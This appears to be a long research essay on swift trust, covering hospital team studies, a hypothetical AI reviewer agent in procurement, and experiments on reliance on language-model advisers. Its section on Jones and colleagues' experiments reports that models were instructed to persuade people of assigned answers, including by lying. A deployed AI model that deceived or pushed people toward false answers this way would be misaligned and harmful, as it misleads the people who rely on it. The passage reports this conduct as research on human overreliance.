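A study with a control group found a smaller effect. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used emergency department records from 2007 to 2010 to compare physicians who drew patients from a common pool with physicians who had their own queues. Stays under separate queues were 17% shorter than the control group's. The study tests only one feature of the pods, that someone is responsible for each patient from the start, but it suggests that this feature helps.

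Pods with clear roles can still coordinate poorly. Valentine (2018), in *When Equity Seems Unfair*, compared four emergency departments whose pods had the same roles, and interviewed nearly 170 of their staff. Coordination was good in two departments and poor in the other two, where people did little beyond their own jobs. The difference lay in how patients were assigned to pods. Where the system forced exactly equal numbers on every pod, staff found it stressful but felt that they were all in it together. Where the system was only meant to be fair, staff saw colleagues dodge work and stopped doing extra for fear of being taken for suckers. City Hospital assigned patients in strict rotation, so it may have had the same advantage without anyone remarking on it.

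### What makes a human role informative

When a nurse in a pod meets a resident for the first time, she can predict that he knows how to read an X-ray, is allowed to order drugs, and has to get the attending's approval. She can predict this from his role because he has been through years of medical training, which incompetent people seldom finish. A licensing body and the hospital have each checked him, so she doesn't need to. He can also lose his job or his license if he is careless, which gives him a reason to do what his role requires even among people he will never see again.

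Qualifications don't vary much within a pod because the hospital checks them before anyone's first shift. A similar lack of variation may help explain why certificates didn't predict trust among the project managers whom Kroeger and colleagues surveyed. If every teammate has the required qualification, it can't make one seem more trustworthy than another.

Colleagues also maintain roles as they work. In *Gaffers, gofers, and grips*, Bechky (2006) studied film crews, which also form for one project and then disband. Crew members taught each other what a role required by thanking people enthusiastically, admonishing them politely and joking about their roles. Someone corrected on one set can apply the lesson on the next.

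City Hospital had all of this before the redesign. The nurses and doctors were trained and licensed, but a patient could still wait hours between steps. People knew from a stranger's role what he could do, but not which stranger they were working with or whether he cared about the same patients. The pod added a boundary, which showed them who they were working with, and joint responsibility, which largely assured them that those people cared about the same patients.

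Having such distinct roles probably helped. Valentine and Edmondson note that cross-functional teams in product development, which resemble pods, have had mixed results. They suggest that emergency care is easier to organize into pods because policy, and sometimes law, already determines what nurses do and what physicians decide.

### Why some overlap helps

But when roles are distinct, nobody can step in for a colleague. Aggarwal, Mayo and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Cognitive versatility and adaptation to fluid participation in hospital emergency department teams*, using 2011 records of 342 teams in a 12-bed department. Each team had an attending and, on average, seven nurses. About half the teams also had a nurse practitioner, who trained first as a nurse and can also do most of an attending's work. The team's roles overlapped when a nurse practitioner was on shift and were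 largely disconnected otherwise.

After adjusting for workload and staffing, the researchers found that teams with disconnected roles handed over about 3.2 more patients to the next shift than other teams. The average was 7.8. Their patients also stayed longer than others with the same diagnosis. But the result depends heavily on the adjustments. The hospital scheduled nurse practitioners for its busiest hours, so before adjustment, the teams without one handed over fewer patients. When the researchers compared only 132 teams with similar workloads and numbers of nurses, the gap shrank to about 1.6 patients and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Overlapping roles may well make teams more efficient, but this is weak evidence for it.

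The study also didn't measure whether overlap helps people catch mistakes, which matters more to anyone who wants a reviewer. The best account of that is *Learning from Error*, for which Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams aboard several large naval vessels. The teams made a surprising number of errors, but they caught and corrected nearly all of them before the errors left the team.

Seifert and Hutchins list four things that a person needs in order to catch someone else's error:

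- access to the faulty work, or to some sign of it
- enough knowledge to have an expectation that the work can violate
- attention to spare
- a perspective from which the error shows

The teams had the first two together because of how navigators' careers progress. A novice starts by reading bearings (directions to landmarks) through a telescopic sight, and later moves up to plotting them on a chart. The plotter has therefore done the job of everyone who sends him numbers, so his knowledge overlaps with theirs and he knows how each number might go wrong. He also uses the numbers differently. To the person at the sight, a bearing may be just three digits to read off a scale, while the plotter has to draw it as a line. Two lines would be enough to fix the ship's position, but he draws three. They should nearly meet at a point, and if one bearing is wrong, they form a conspicuously large triangle.

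So overlap helps when two people know the same job but approach it in different ways. A plotter who read the same scale through the same sight would be more likely to repeat the mistake. Seifert and Hutchins didn't compare these crews with crews whose roles didn't overlap, so they offered an explanation of what they saw but didn't test it.

Studies of medication errors suggest that this kind of checking is more likely to catch missing information than wrong information. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* covered 534 prescriptions that intensive-care nurses dealt with, 286 of which contained errors. Of those errors, 94% were omissions, such as a missing route for the drug. A nurse needs the route to do her own job, so she is likely to notice when it isn't there. A wrong dose is harder to spot, because if the order itself is wrong, the bag will still match it. *Characteristics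 of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes 60 errors with chemotherapy, 25 of which began when a doctor prescribed or transcribed the order. All 25 got past the pharmacists and nurses to the patient, and most were overdoses. However, a collection of known errors probably underrepresents the ones that a pharmacist quietly fixed.

Overlap may also depend on familiarity, which short-lived partners lack. In *Clarifying workforce flexibility from a division of labor perspective*, emergency doctors and nurses could share many tasks because a stable core of experienced staff knew each other's roles well.

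### An agent called "reviewer"

None of these teams included an AI agent, so we can only reason about whether the mechanism carries over to agents. Suppose the program that started the purchasing officer's agent also starts a second one, labeled "reviewer", which reads the comparison of bids and marks it approved. To the officer, this looks like a small pod made up of an analyst, a reviewer and herself. Here is how the reviewer's role compares with a nurse's or a resident's.

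| Support behind a human role | Does the "reviewer" have it? | What the hospital could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Known duties | Yes, in its instructions, though the officer may not have seen them | A short public description of what it checks |
| Training for the role | Only general training, plus the instructions | A test on this kind of work |
| A license | No | Approval of a particular setup after it passes the test |
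| Sanctions | No, the agent ends with the task | Withdrawal of the setup, and a named person who answers for it |
| Correction by colleagues | Within the session only | Someone who turns complaints into better instructions |
| A boundary | Only if the officer can see which agents worked on the bids | A list of them attached to each comparison |
| Joint responsibility | No, it bears none of the consequences | A human owner for each contract |
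| Useful overlap | Knowledge probably, a different perspective perhaps not | Different documents, tasks or models for the two agents |

The reviewer starts with the parts of a role that are easy to write down. The hospital has to supply most of the rest, and only people can provide joint responsibility. Researchers have directly tested ways to split proposing, checking and answering for the result between people and AI, but their experiments were quite unlike these field studies.

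The hospital can use the navigators' four conditions to check quickly whether the reviewer can do its job at all. If the reviewer receives only the finished comparison, it lacks access, so it can catch a sum that doesn't add up but not a price that the analyst misread from a scanned page. If nobody told it that the hospital requires delivery within 30 days, it has no expectation that would make a late delivery date look wrong. Attention should be less of a problem because the reviewer has no other job, like the evaluator on some of the ships, who watched the team's work without taking part. Perspective is the most likely weak point when both agents run on the same model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. One remedy, based on the plotter's triangle, is to have the reviewer add up the line items in each bid and compare the result with the total in the supplier's cover letter, rather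 than asking it whether the comparison looks right. A misread price would then show up as a mismatch even if the reviewer didn't suspect one.

A test for the reviewer role should measure how often the reviewer stops a bad comparison and how often it stops a good one. The hospital could run this test on 200 old comparisons, half of them containing an error. Measuring the accuracy of the model's own comparisons, which the hospital could already do on old tenders, isn't enough to test it as a reviewer.

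Suppose one comparison in five contains a serious error, and the reviewer stops 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 comparisons, it would approve 6 bad ones and 72 good ones, so an approved comparison would have about an 8% chance of being wrong, down from 20%. The officer could reasonably give such an approval some weight. If the test included 100 bad comparisons, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

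The choice of errors matters more than the margin. Easily planted errors, such as changed digits, may not resemble the ones that the analyst agent makes. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of planted errors but only 25% of the analyst's own, because it misreads the same tables. It then approves 15 bad comparisons along with the 72 good ones, so an approved comparison still has a 17% chance of being wrong. The label, the instructions and the test score would be the same as before. The hospital should therefore build the test from mistakes that the analyst made on old tenders.

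Even with a good test, the hospital has no substitute for sanctions unless it finds out about later failures. In a pod, a resident could learn within a couple of hours that nobody had drawn the blood, because the patient was still there waiting. If both agents misread a penalty clause, the hospital may not discover the mistake until a shipment arrives late, months after the agents have shut down. If it recorded which setup approved the contract, it can still stop using that setup and recheck the other contracts that setup approved.

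## Language-model advisers with no track record: four experiments

The hospital would learn of a misread penalty clause once a shipment arrived late, but many people who take advice from a language model never find out whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In four experiments, participants discussed puzzles with an adviser they knew nothing about. The researchers controlled how often the adviser was right and told only some participants the correct answers along the way.

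### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Most of the questions were puzzles that people tend to get wrong. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls. On average, participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about what random guessing would give.

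Each participant then discussed five of these questions by text message with "an advisor". In the first two experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. For each question, the researchers assigned the model an answer and told it to persuade the participant of it, by lying if that helped. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one. Participants then answered the question again.

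The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. In the first two experiments, its answer in that conversation was right for about half the participants, whatever its record. The main measure was how many people switched to its answer on this last question.

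The instructions warned everyone that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. With no unwarned group for comparison, the experiments can't show whether the warning helped, but reliance was high despite it.

### Four right answers or four wrong ones

The first experiment had 123 psychology undergraduates, who saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95% switched if their adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. The difference between the best and worst records is well supported, but either of the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

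People learned from the record, but 61% switching seems far too high for an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The rate was high partly because the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Participants' prior expectations of chatbots may also have played a part, though the researchers didn't measure them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one success and one failure to the count. By this rule, someone with no expectations who saw four wrong answers would put the chance of a right answer next time at 1 in 6, and should pick the opposite of what the adviser recommended. But someone whose experience with chatbots amounted to 18 right answers out of 20 would still put the chance at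 19 in 26, or 73%, after four more wrong ones, which is enough to outweigh a hunch. Strong imported information can therefore make it reasonable to keep following an adviser after a run of errors.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other undergraduates, who never saw the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no difference to whether people switched; 90% did if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had never been right.

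The adviser's accuracy made a small difference to what participants thought of it. At the end, they rated how often it had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that was always right and 4.0 for each of the others. In the first experiment, too, people rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and most of them followed it anyway. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which feedback can fail to calibrate people: it may not change the belief they report, may change it too little, or may change it without changing their reliance. The low rating and the 61% rate of following the adviser look like an example of the third.

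### When people had the right answer already

Some of this switching was reasonable rather than overreliance, because participants had little to lose by taking advice. They were only slightly more confident in their answers to the last question than if they had guessed, and about half of those answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who switched gave up a correct belief. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 undergraduates to see the correct answers or not. The first two experiments had tested these two conditions at different times. About half of the participants had conversations with the adviser, as before, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct without giving reasons.

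Overall, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. The table shows how this depended on feedback and on the adviser's record.

| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

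Without feedback, people again failed to tell the good adviser from the bad one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. They could clearly tell the two apart when they received feedback, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people need ground-truth feedback to calibrate their reliance.

But feedback also made people more likely to accept a good adviser's mistake. Among people who had seen proof that the adviser's first four answers were right, 67% accepted its fifth, wrong one, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Across both kinds of adviser, about 40% of people with feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 44% of those without it. Feedback mainly shifted reliance from the adviser with the bad record to the one with the good record. That is sensible if records predict future accuracy, but it doesn't help people recognize when a good adviser is wrong.

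The comparison between conversations and hints has a flaw. The instructions described the hints as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", while people in conversations were talking to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have put some people off, so the reasons given in conversation may explain less of the gap than they seem to.

### Learning without being told the answer

The second experiment's result surprised the researchers, because *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) had found that people can tell better advisers from worse ones even when nobody tells them the right answers. In that study, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and said which held more. Four recorded advisers, who differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched it, then gave their opinions.

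Their explanation is that people use their own judgment as a stand-in for the truth. If a person is right with probability a and an independent adviser with probability b, on a question with two answers, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The volunteers were right about 71% of the time. They would agree on about 63% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on about 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. Agreement is therefore a weak sign of an adviser's accuracy, but it becomes a better one if people give more weight to disagreement when they are sure of their own answers.

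If a is exactly 50%, however, the formula gives 50% whatever b is, so agreement carries no information. The participants who talked to GPT-4.5 were in this situation. On the four questions that built up the adviser's record, each participant had been right twice and wrong twice, always with great confidence, and the adviser agreed with exactly half of their answers. Jones and colleagues point out that this may have prevented participants from learning the way the dot-counters did. Their experiments therefore show that people need feedback when their own knowledge is no guide, but people who know a subject well may need it less.

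The purchasing officer does know procurement. If she worked out a few lines of the comparison herself before looking at the agent's figures, and was right 90% of the time, she would agree with an 80% accurate agent on 74% of lines and with a 60% accurate one on 58%. But she would need several dozen lines to tell the two apart reliably. The method also fails if she and the agent make the same mistakes, for instance because neither can read a scanned price. Pescetelli and Yeung found predictable distortions of this kind when people's errors were correlated with their advisers'.

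*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides more evidence on feedback. The researchers gave people questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and a chatbot they could consult. They had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong one to others. In the first study, people who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In the third study, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. It also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so its members had become better at choosing when to follow the chatbot, not just warier of it.

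The same participants received both the payment and the feedback, so the study can't show which helped. They also did better on a question they had to answer without the chatbot (64% correct against 42%), which suggests that they were trying harder. Because the chatbot's errors were spread randomly across questions, feedback on earlier answers could show people that it made mistakes, but not which answer to doubt next. To reject wrong answers, they had to work on the problem themselves. Jones and colleagues didn't pay for accuracy, so their design isolates the effect of feedback better, but their participants had less reason to make that effort.

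### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a language model, this time GPT-5, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and assigned some of them to play the adviser, with the same instructions to persuade. The remaining 263 people received advice, and all of them got feedback. Before the last question, the adviser had been right either every time or half the time.

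Participants ended up giving the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The conversations that began with a disagreement are a better measure of reliance, because participants had to change their answer to match the adviser's.

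| Conversations counted | Language model | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All five, including those that began in agreement | 83% | 65% |
| First conversation, if the adviser disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| Last conversation, after an adviser was always right | 90% | 51% |
| Last conversation, after an adviser was right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The model's advantage was 33 points at the first disagreement, compared with 18 points in the headline figures. A good track record helped the model a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers.

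The human advisers were at a disadvantage, though. They were strangers arguing about physics and probability, often with little knowledge of either, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Even when assigned the true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the model did so in about 5%. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback could confirm that such an adviser's answer was right, but the explanation would still have sounded unconvincing. A procurement analyst arguing about bids would compete much better with the model.

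The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to the label "AI", because nobody told them whether their adviser was a human or an AI. At the end, 94% of those who had talked to the model guessed correctly that it was an AI system. Among those who had talked to a human, 53% also thought their adviser was an AI system, and they were about as likely to have switched as the rest. If the category cue had mattered much, their switching rate should have differed, but the group was small and people made this judgment after five conversations.

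### Does reliance start high?

Jones and colleagues concluded that people's reliance on the adviser starts high and falls when they see it make errors. They had expected people to begin warily and rely on the adviser more as they saw it succeed.

In the fourth experiment, 83% of people switched to the model's answer at the first disagreement, before the model had any track record. After it had given four right answers, 90% switched, which was not a statistically significant rise, but after two right and two wrong answers, only 55% did. In the second experiment, where nobody saw any evidence of errors, reliance stayed high throughout and ended at about the same level as reliance on the perfect adviser in the first experiment.

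The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the researchers' own follow-up analysis casts doubt on the second. In the first conversation, the always-right adviser was arguing for the truth, and true claims turned out to be easier to defend. In the last conversation it was right only half the time, so the 83% comes from an easier task than the 90%.

A fairer baseline is the first conversation with the adviser that was right half the time, because it had no record yet. In that conversation, 74% of people switched. A perfect record raised the figure by 16 points, to 90%, and a mixed record lowered it by 19 points, to 55%. These numbers suggest that people gained trust in the model about as readily as they lost it. But the baseline rests on few conversations, and with a different baseline the rise was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.098), so it is too early to be sure.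 The data do show that people relied heavily on the adviser before they had any evidence about it.

### True and false claims in the first conversation

Even in these early conversations, participants were more likely to follow the adviser when it was right. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, when the adviser disagreed with the participant, 84% of participants switched if it argued for the true answer and 57% if it argued for the false one.

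The gap was much smaller in the first conversations of the third experiment without feedback (65% against 59%) and could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments it was 82% against 60%, so it is fairly safe to say that people showed some discernment. One-line hints showed no such gap, so people seem to have needed to hear the argument for an answer before they could find fault with it. They also needed to feel sure of their own answer. The researchers estimated that truth gave the adviser an advantage of about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident.

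However, confidence is an unreliable protection, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask for advice on things they are unsure about, where the estimated advantage of truth almost disappears.

Strangely, participants never used this discernment to judge the adviser. In the second experiment, participants who received no feedback often resisted false claims in the early conversations, but by the last one they were as willing to follow the adviser that had made those claims as any other. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An officer could likewise correct a delivery date that she knows is wrong and still sign off on the other forty figures in the comparison.

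### Swift trust, good arguments or uncertainty

High reliance on an adviser with no track record could be a sign of swift trust, but people may also have switched because the adviser argued well or because they had no firm opinion to begin with.

Uncertainty clearly affects how often people switch. Without feedback, 89% switched in the second experiment, where people were unsure of their answers, and 44% in the third, where they were confident and right. But 44% is still far above the rate of about 3% that the researchers would expect by chance.

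The hints help to separate trust in the source from the effect of its arguments. In the third experiment, when participants disagreed with the AI assistant on their first question, about 30% of people with feedback switched after reading a bare hint, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. Nobody had seen a track record at that point. If the bare hint measures trust in the source alone, swift trust accounts for a substantial part of the reliance, but the conversation adds at least as much again.

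Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also found that language models argue effectively. They paid quiz-takers for correct answers, which Jones and colleagues did not, and paid human persuaders for success. Quiz-takers chose the answer urged on them 67.5% of the time when the persuader was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person. The gap was larger for false answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for true ones (88.6% against 85.1%). From the wording of the messages, the researchers suspect that the model persuaded people by expressing more conviction. Its advantage faded over repeated interactions, which suggests that some of the effect comes from novelty, or that people with money at stake become more skeptical.

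Participants' trust in an adviser is hard to separate completely from the effect of its arguments. If the adviser explains that a helium balloon moves forward in an accelerating car because the heavier air piles up at the back, a participant who can't check this will be persuaded only if they already trust the adviser to some extent. Most plausibly, people presumed the adviser was competent, as the theory in the 1996 chapter would predict, and its fluent explanations then confirmed the presumption. To measure the presumption by itself, the researchers would have had to ask about it before the first message, but they asked only at the end.

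### From these advisers to a short-lived agent

Unlike a short-lived agent such as the purchasing officer's, the adviser in these experiments could refer back to earlier conversations, because all five took place in the same context window (the text that a model can draw on when it replies). Its instructions also told it to build rapport. The results from the first conversation apply best to short-lived agents, because the adviser had no history with the participant at that point. The later results show how people respond to a partner who stays. It is unknown whether people would apply what they learned about one agent to the next instance with the same setup.

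The researchers also told the model to persuade people of answers regardless of whether they were true. An ordinary agent isn't supposed to do that and will usually argue for what its own analysis supports. Its errors may be easier to spot because it hasn't been told to defend them, or harder to spot because they may be more plausible than an assigned answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may persuade differently. For example, GPT-5 never gave in to a participant in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 sometimes did.

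The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, who had nothing to gain from being right. Professionals with a contract at stake might check the advice more. But students who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade about that subject. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The fourth experiment found the same effect of a good record among older adults, but it had no group without feedback.

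Even so, the hospital has good reason to give its officers feedback sooner than they would get it from suppliers' late shipments. It could have someone redo a sample of comparisons each week and show officers what the agents got wrong. The sample shouldn't be too small, because an agent setup that is right 80% of the time will get four comparisons in a row right about 41% of the time. The third experiment suggests that such a run would make an officer more likely to accept the next comparison even if it is wrong. With 20 comparisons, the chance of a perfect record falls to about 1%.

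## What an agent is called and how it is presented

The hospital's officers would gradually learn from weekly samples how often its agents are wrong. But on her first morning with a new agent, the purchasing officer can judge it by little more than its name, its title and the tone of its messages. Someone could easily change all three without changing any figures in the comparison. If the change misled her, she might think better of the agent, check its work less, or check as much as before but accept more wrong figures. Researchers have measured all of these effects, though seldom in the same experiment, and one can occur without the others.

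### Predictions from robotics

The theory closest to her situation concerns robots. Haring, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*, extended the 1996 idea to temporary teams that include robots. Patel, Napoli and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-Robot Teams*, derived predictions from two parts of that model, surface-level cues (a robot's physical characteristics) and imported information (such as what people have heard about it). They expect high swift trust when a robot looks similar to its teammates and people have heard good things about it, low swift trust when it looks different and people have heard bad things, and medium swift trust when the two conflict.

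This scheme predicts medium trust both for a humanoid robot with a history of breakdowns and for a robot that looks like a metal box but has an excellent reputation. It therefore doesn't show a designer whether improving a robot's looks or its reputation matters more. It also predicts only how much people will trust a robot, not whether the robot deserves their trust.

Direct tests are scarce. Patel, Phillips and Lazzara (2022), in *Updating the paradigm*, announced a study of both factors, but its results don't seem to have appeared. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, had 22 people search a mock fire scene in Bristol with two wheeled robots they had never seen before. Everyone worked with the same robots, and the researchers varied only whether the robots stopped responding partway through, so the comparison can't show which cues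 created the initial trust. Fifteen of the participants had no experience with robots, and Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that such people may import their opinion of the organization that supplies the robot. The officer's first impression of an agent may similarly depend on what she thinks of the hospital's IT department.

The model's main predictions are therefore still largely untested on robots. Experiments with language models have varied similar things, but to answer other questions.

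### Machine, tool or companion

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people different things about a chatbot's motives before they used it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but those who came to see its motives as caring also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. These ratings don't measure how much people relied on the chatbot.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both beliefs and reliance. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for writing good requests. The third presented them as companions,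 and its narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 mental activities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

| Type of mental capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
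| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The overall difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were drawing some conclusions beyond what the video said. But they still rated the models' emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

Viewers of the companion video reported less trust in the models' outputs on average than viewers of the tool video (4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77). The other two groups fell in between. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust more humanlike partners more, although trusting a program's output isn't quite the same as trusting a teammate. The videos also differed in more than the label. The tool video contained practical advice and ended with a line about getting "reliable information", while the companion video ended with one about knowing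 "when we can trust them". Those endings alone could have caused the difference in trust ratings.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight obscure two-choice questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the government had banned diving at a site and then describing guided dives there.

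The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it had no clear effect on how often they gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 76% after no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. These differences are well within what would be expected by chance.

A small effect is still possible. Participants who rated the models' cognitive capacities more highly also followed Theta more often. If believing in those capacities made people rely on Theta more, the half-point increase in the table would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, far too little to detect with 150 people in each group.

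The machine video did affect how people treated contradictory answers. Across all groups, participants followed 85% of the coherent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

The extra suspicion of contradictory answers couldn't improve anyone's score in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its coherent ones. Participants got about 45% of the questions right in either case. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a sign that something is wrong, so the suspicion might help.

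The companion video's influence may also have weakened with use. Its viewers rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they hadn't yet worked with Theta and 5.41 if they had. However, viewers of the tool video showed a similar decline, and the researchers found no significant change across the groups as a whole. A weakening would resemble the way a meaningless group label lost its influence once students had read how their teammates behaved.

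### A friendlier chatbot

People watch a video before they meet an agent, but they encounter the tone of its messages while deciding whether to check them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 people recruited online. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options and an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot got three questions right and three wrong.

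Some participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an enthusiastic opening and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI system. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

A warm tone had no detectable effect on any of these ways of checking. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opening them for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open these pages. The researchers measured this general trust after the task, so the results don't show whether the warm tone raised it.

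But people who saw the warm version were more likely to accept wrong answers. In the researchers' statistical model, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues stress this result because the effect on right answers just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But that effect was almost the same size, with a corresponding figure of 66%, so it is more natural to conclude that warmth made people follow the chatbot more often whether or not it was right.

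Whether that hurts them depends on how often the agent is right. The warm tone roughly doubles the odds that someone accepts an answer, so a person who would otherwise follow 70% of the answers would follow about 82%. In the earlier example, where the agent gets 80 of 100 questions right, this would raise that person's score from 71 to about 75. If the agent got only 40 right, it would lower the score from 43 to about 42.

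The effect is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyzed right and wrong answers together (p = 0.077). They also adjusted for how confident participants felt and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, and the warm tone may itself have changed both. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no significant effect on how often people answered correctly. This is compatible with the effect on agreement, because a person who rejects one wrong option out of four can still choose another wrong one.

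Yazan and colleagues believe that the tone influenced people without their noticing it. Only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them held it against the chatbot. People often leave things out of such answers, so this is weak evidence about what they noticed.

Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages to check weren't more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. The officer has a better way to check, because she can compare a price in the agent's table with the supplier's own bid.

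### The same documents under different labels

Neither of these experiments gave the AI system a job. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports one that did, in the setting that most resembles the officer's. Human-resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with errors planted in them. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 whom they supervised, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical, and the final analysis covered 813 managers.

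On average, the label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, based on how many of the errors the manager caught and how many of the flagged passages were errors. Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts averaged 0.48, and the estimated effect of the AI employee label was a drop of 0.004.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their organization charts (23% of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey). In this group, the AI employee label lowered the score by 0.07, from 0.44. It also raised the share who asked for another review from 50% to about 72%, even though unnecessary requests carried a penalty. When they divided responsibility for the documents, they assigned about 9 percentage points less to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

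One explanation is that the label "AI employee" sets expectations only for people who have encountered AI employees before. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on an org chart doesn't associate any expectations with the name ALEX-3.

This result warrants caution. If the 23% share also held among those who finished the experiment, only about 60 managers in this group saw each label. The public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organization charts. The detailed analysis plan isn't public.

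Besides the job, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been there. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. A manager might well check a colleague of six months less closely than a new tool, whatever it is called. But managers read that the human Alex had also been there for six months, and in the same group they reviewed his drafts no worse than the tool's.

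Some of the publicity has made the effect look more general than it was. The Boston Consulting Group, which employs several of the researchers, summarized *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as showing that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It didn't mention that the effect was confined to one group. Krass's account for MIT, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does explain that the overall differences weren't significant.

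### Junior assistants and senior experts

No experiment seems to have shown people the same work from a language-model agent under different titles, such as "junior assistant" and "senior expert". The nearest evidence comes from older studies of automated advice. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) found that people screening airline luggage depended more on an automated aid described as a novice than on a human described as one. In *Who's the real expert here?*, by contrast, people favored the human adviser unless the automated one had far more impressive credentials.

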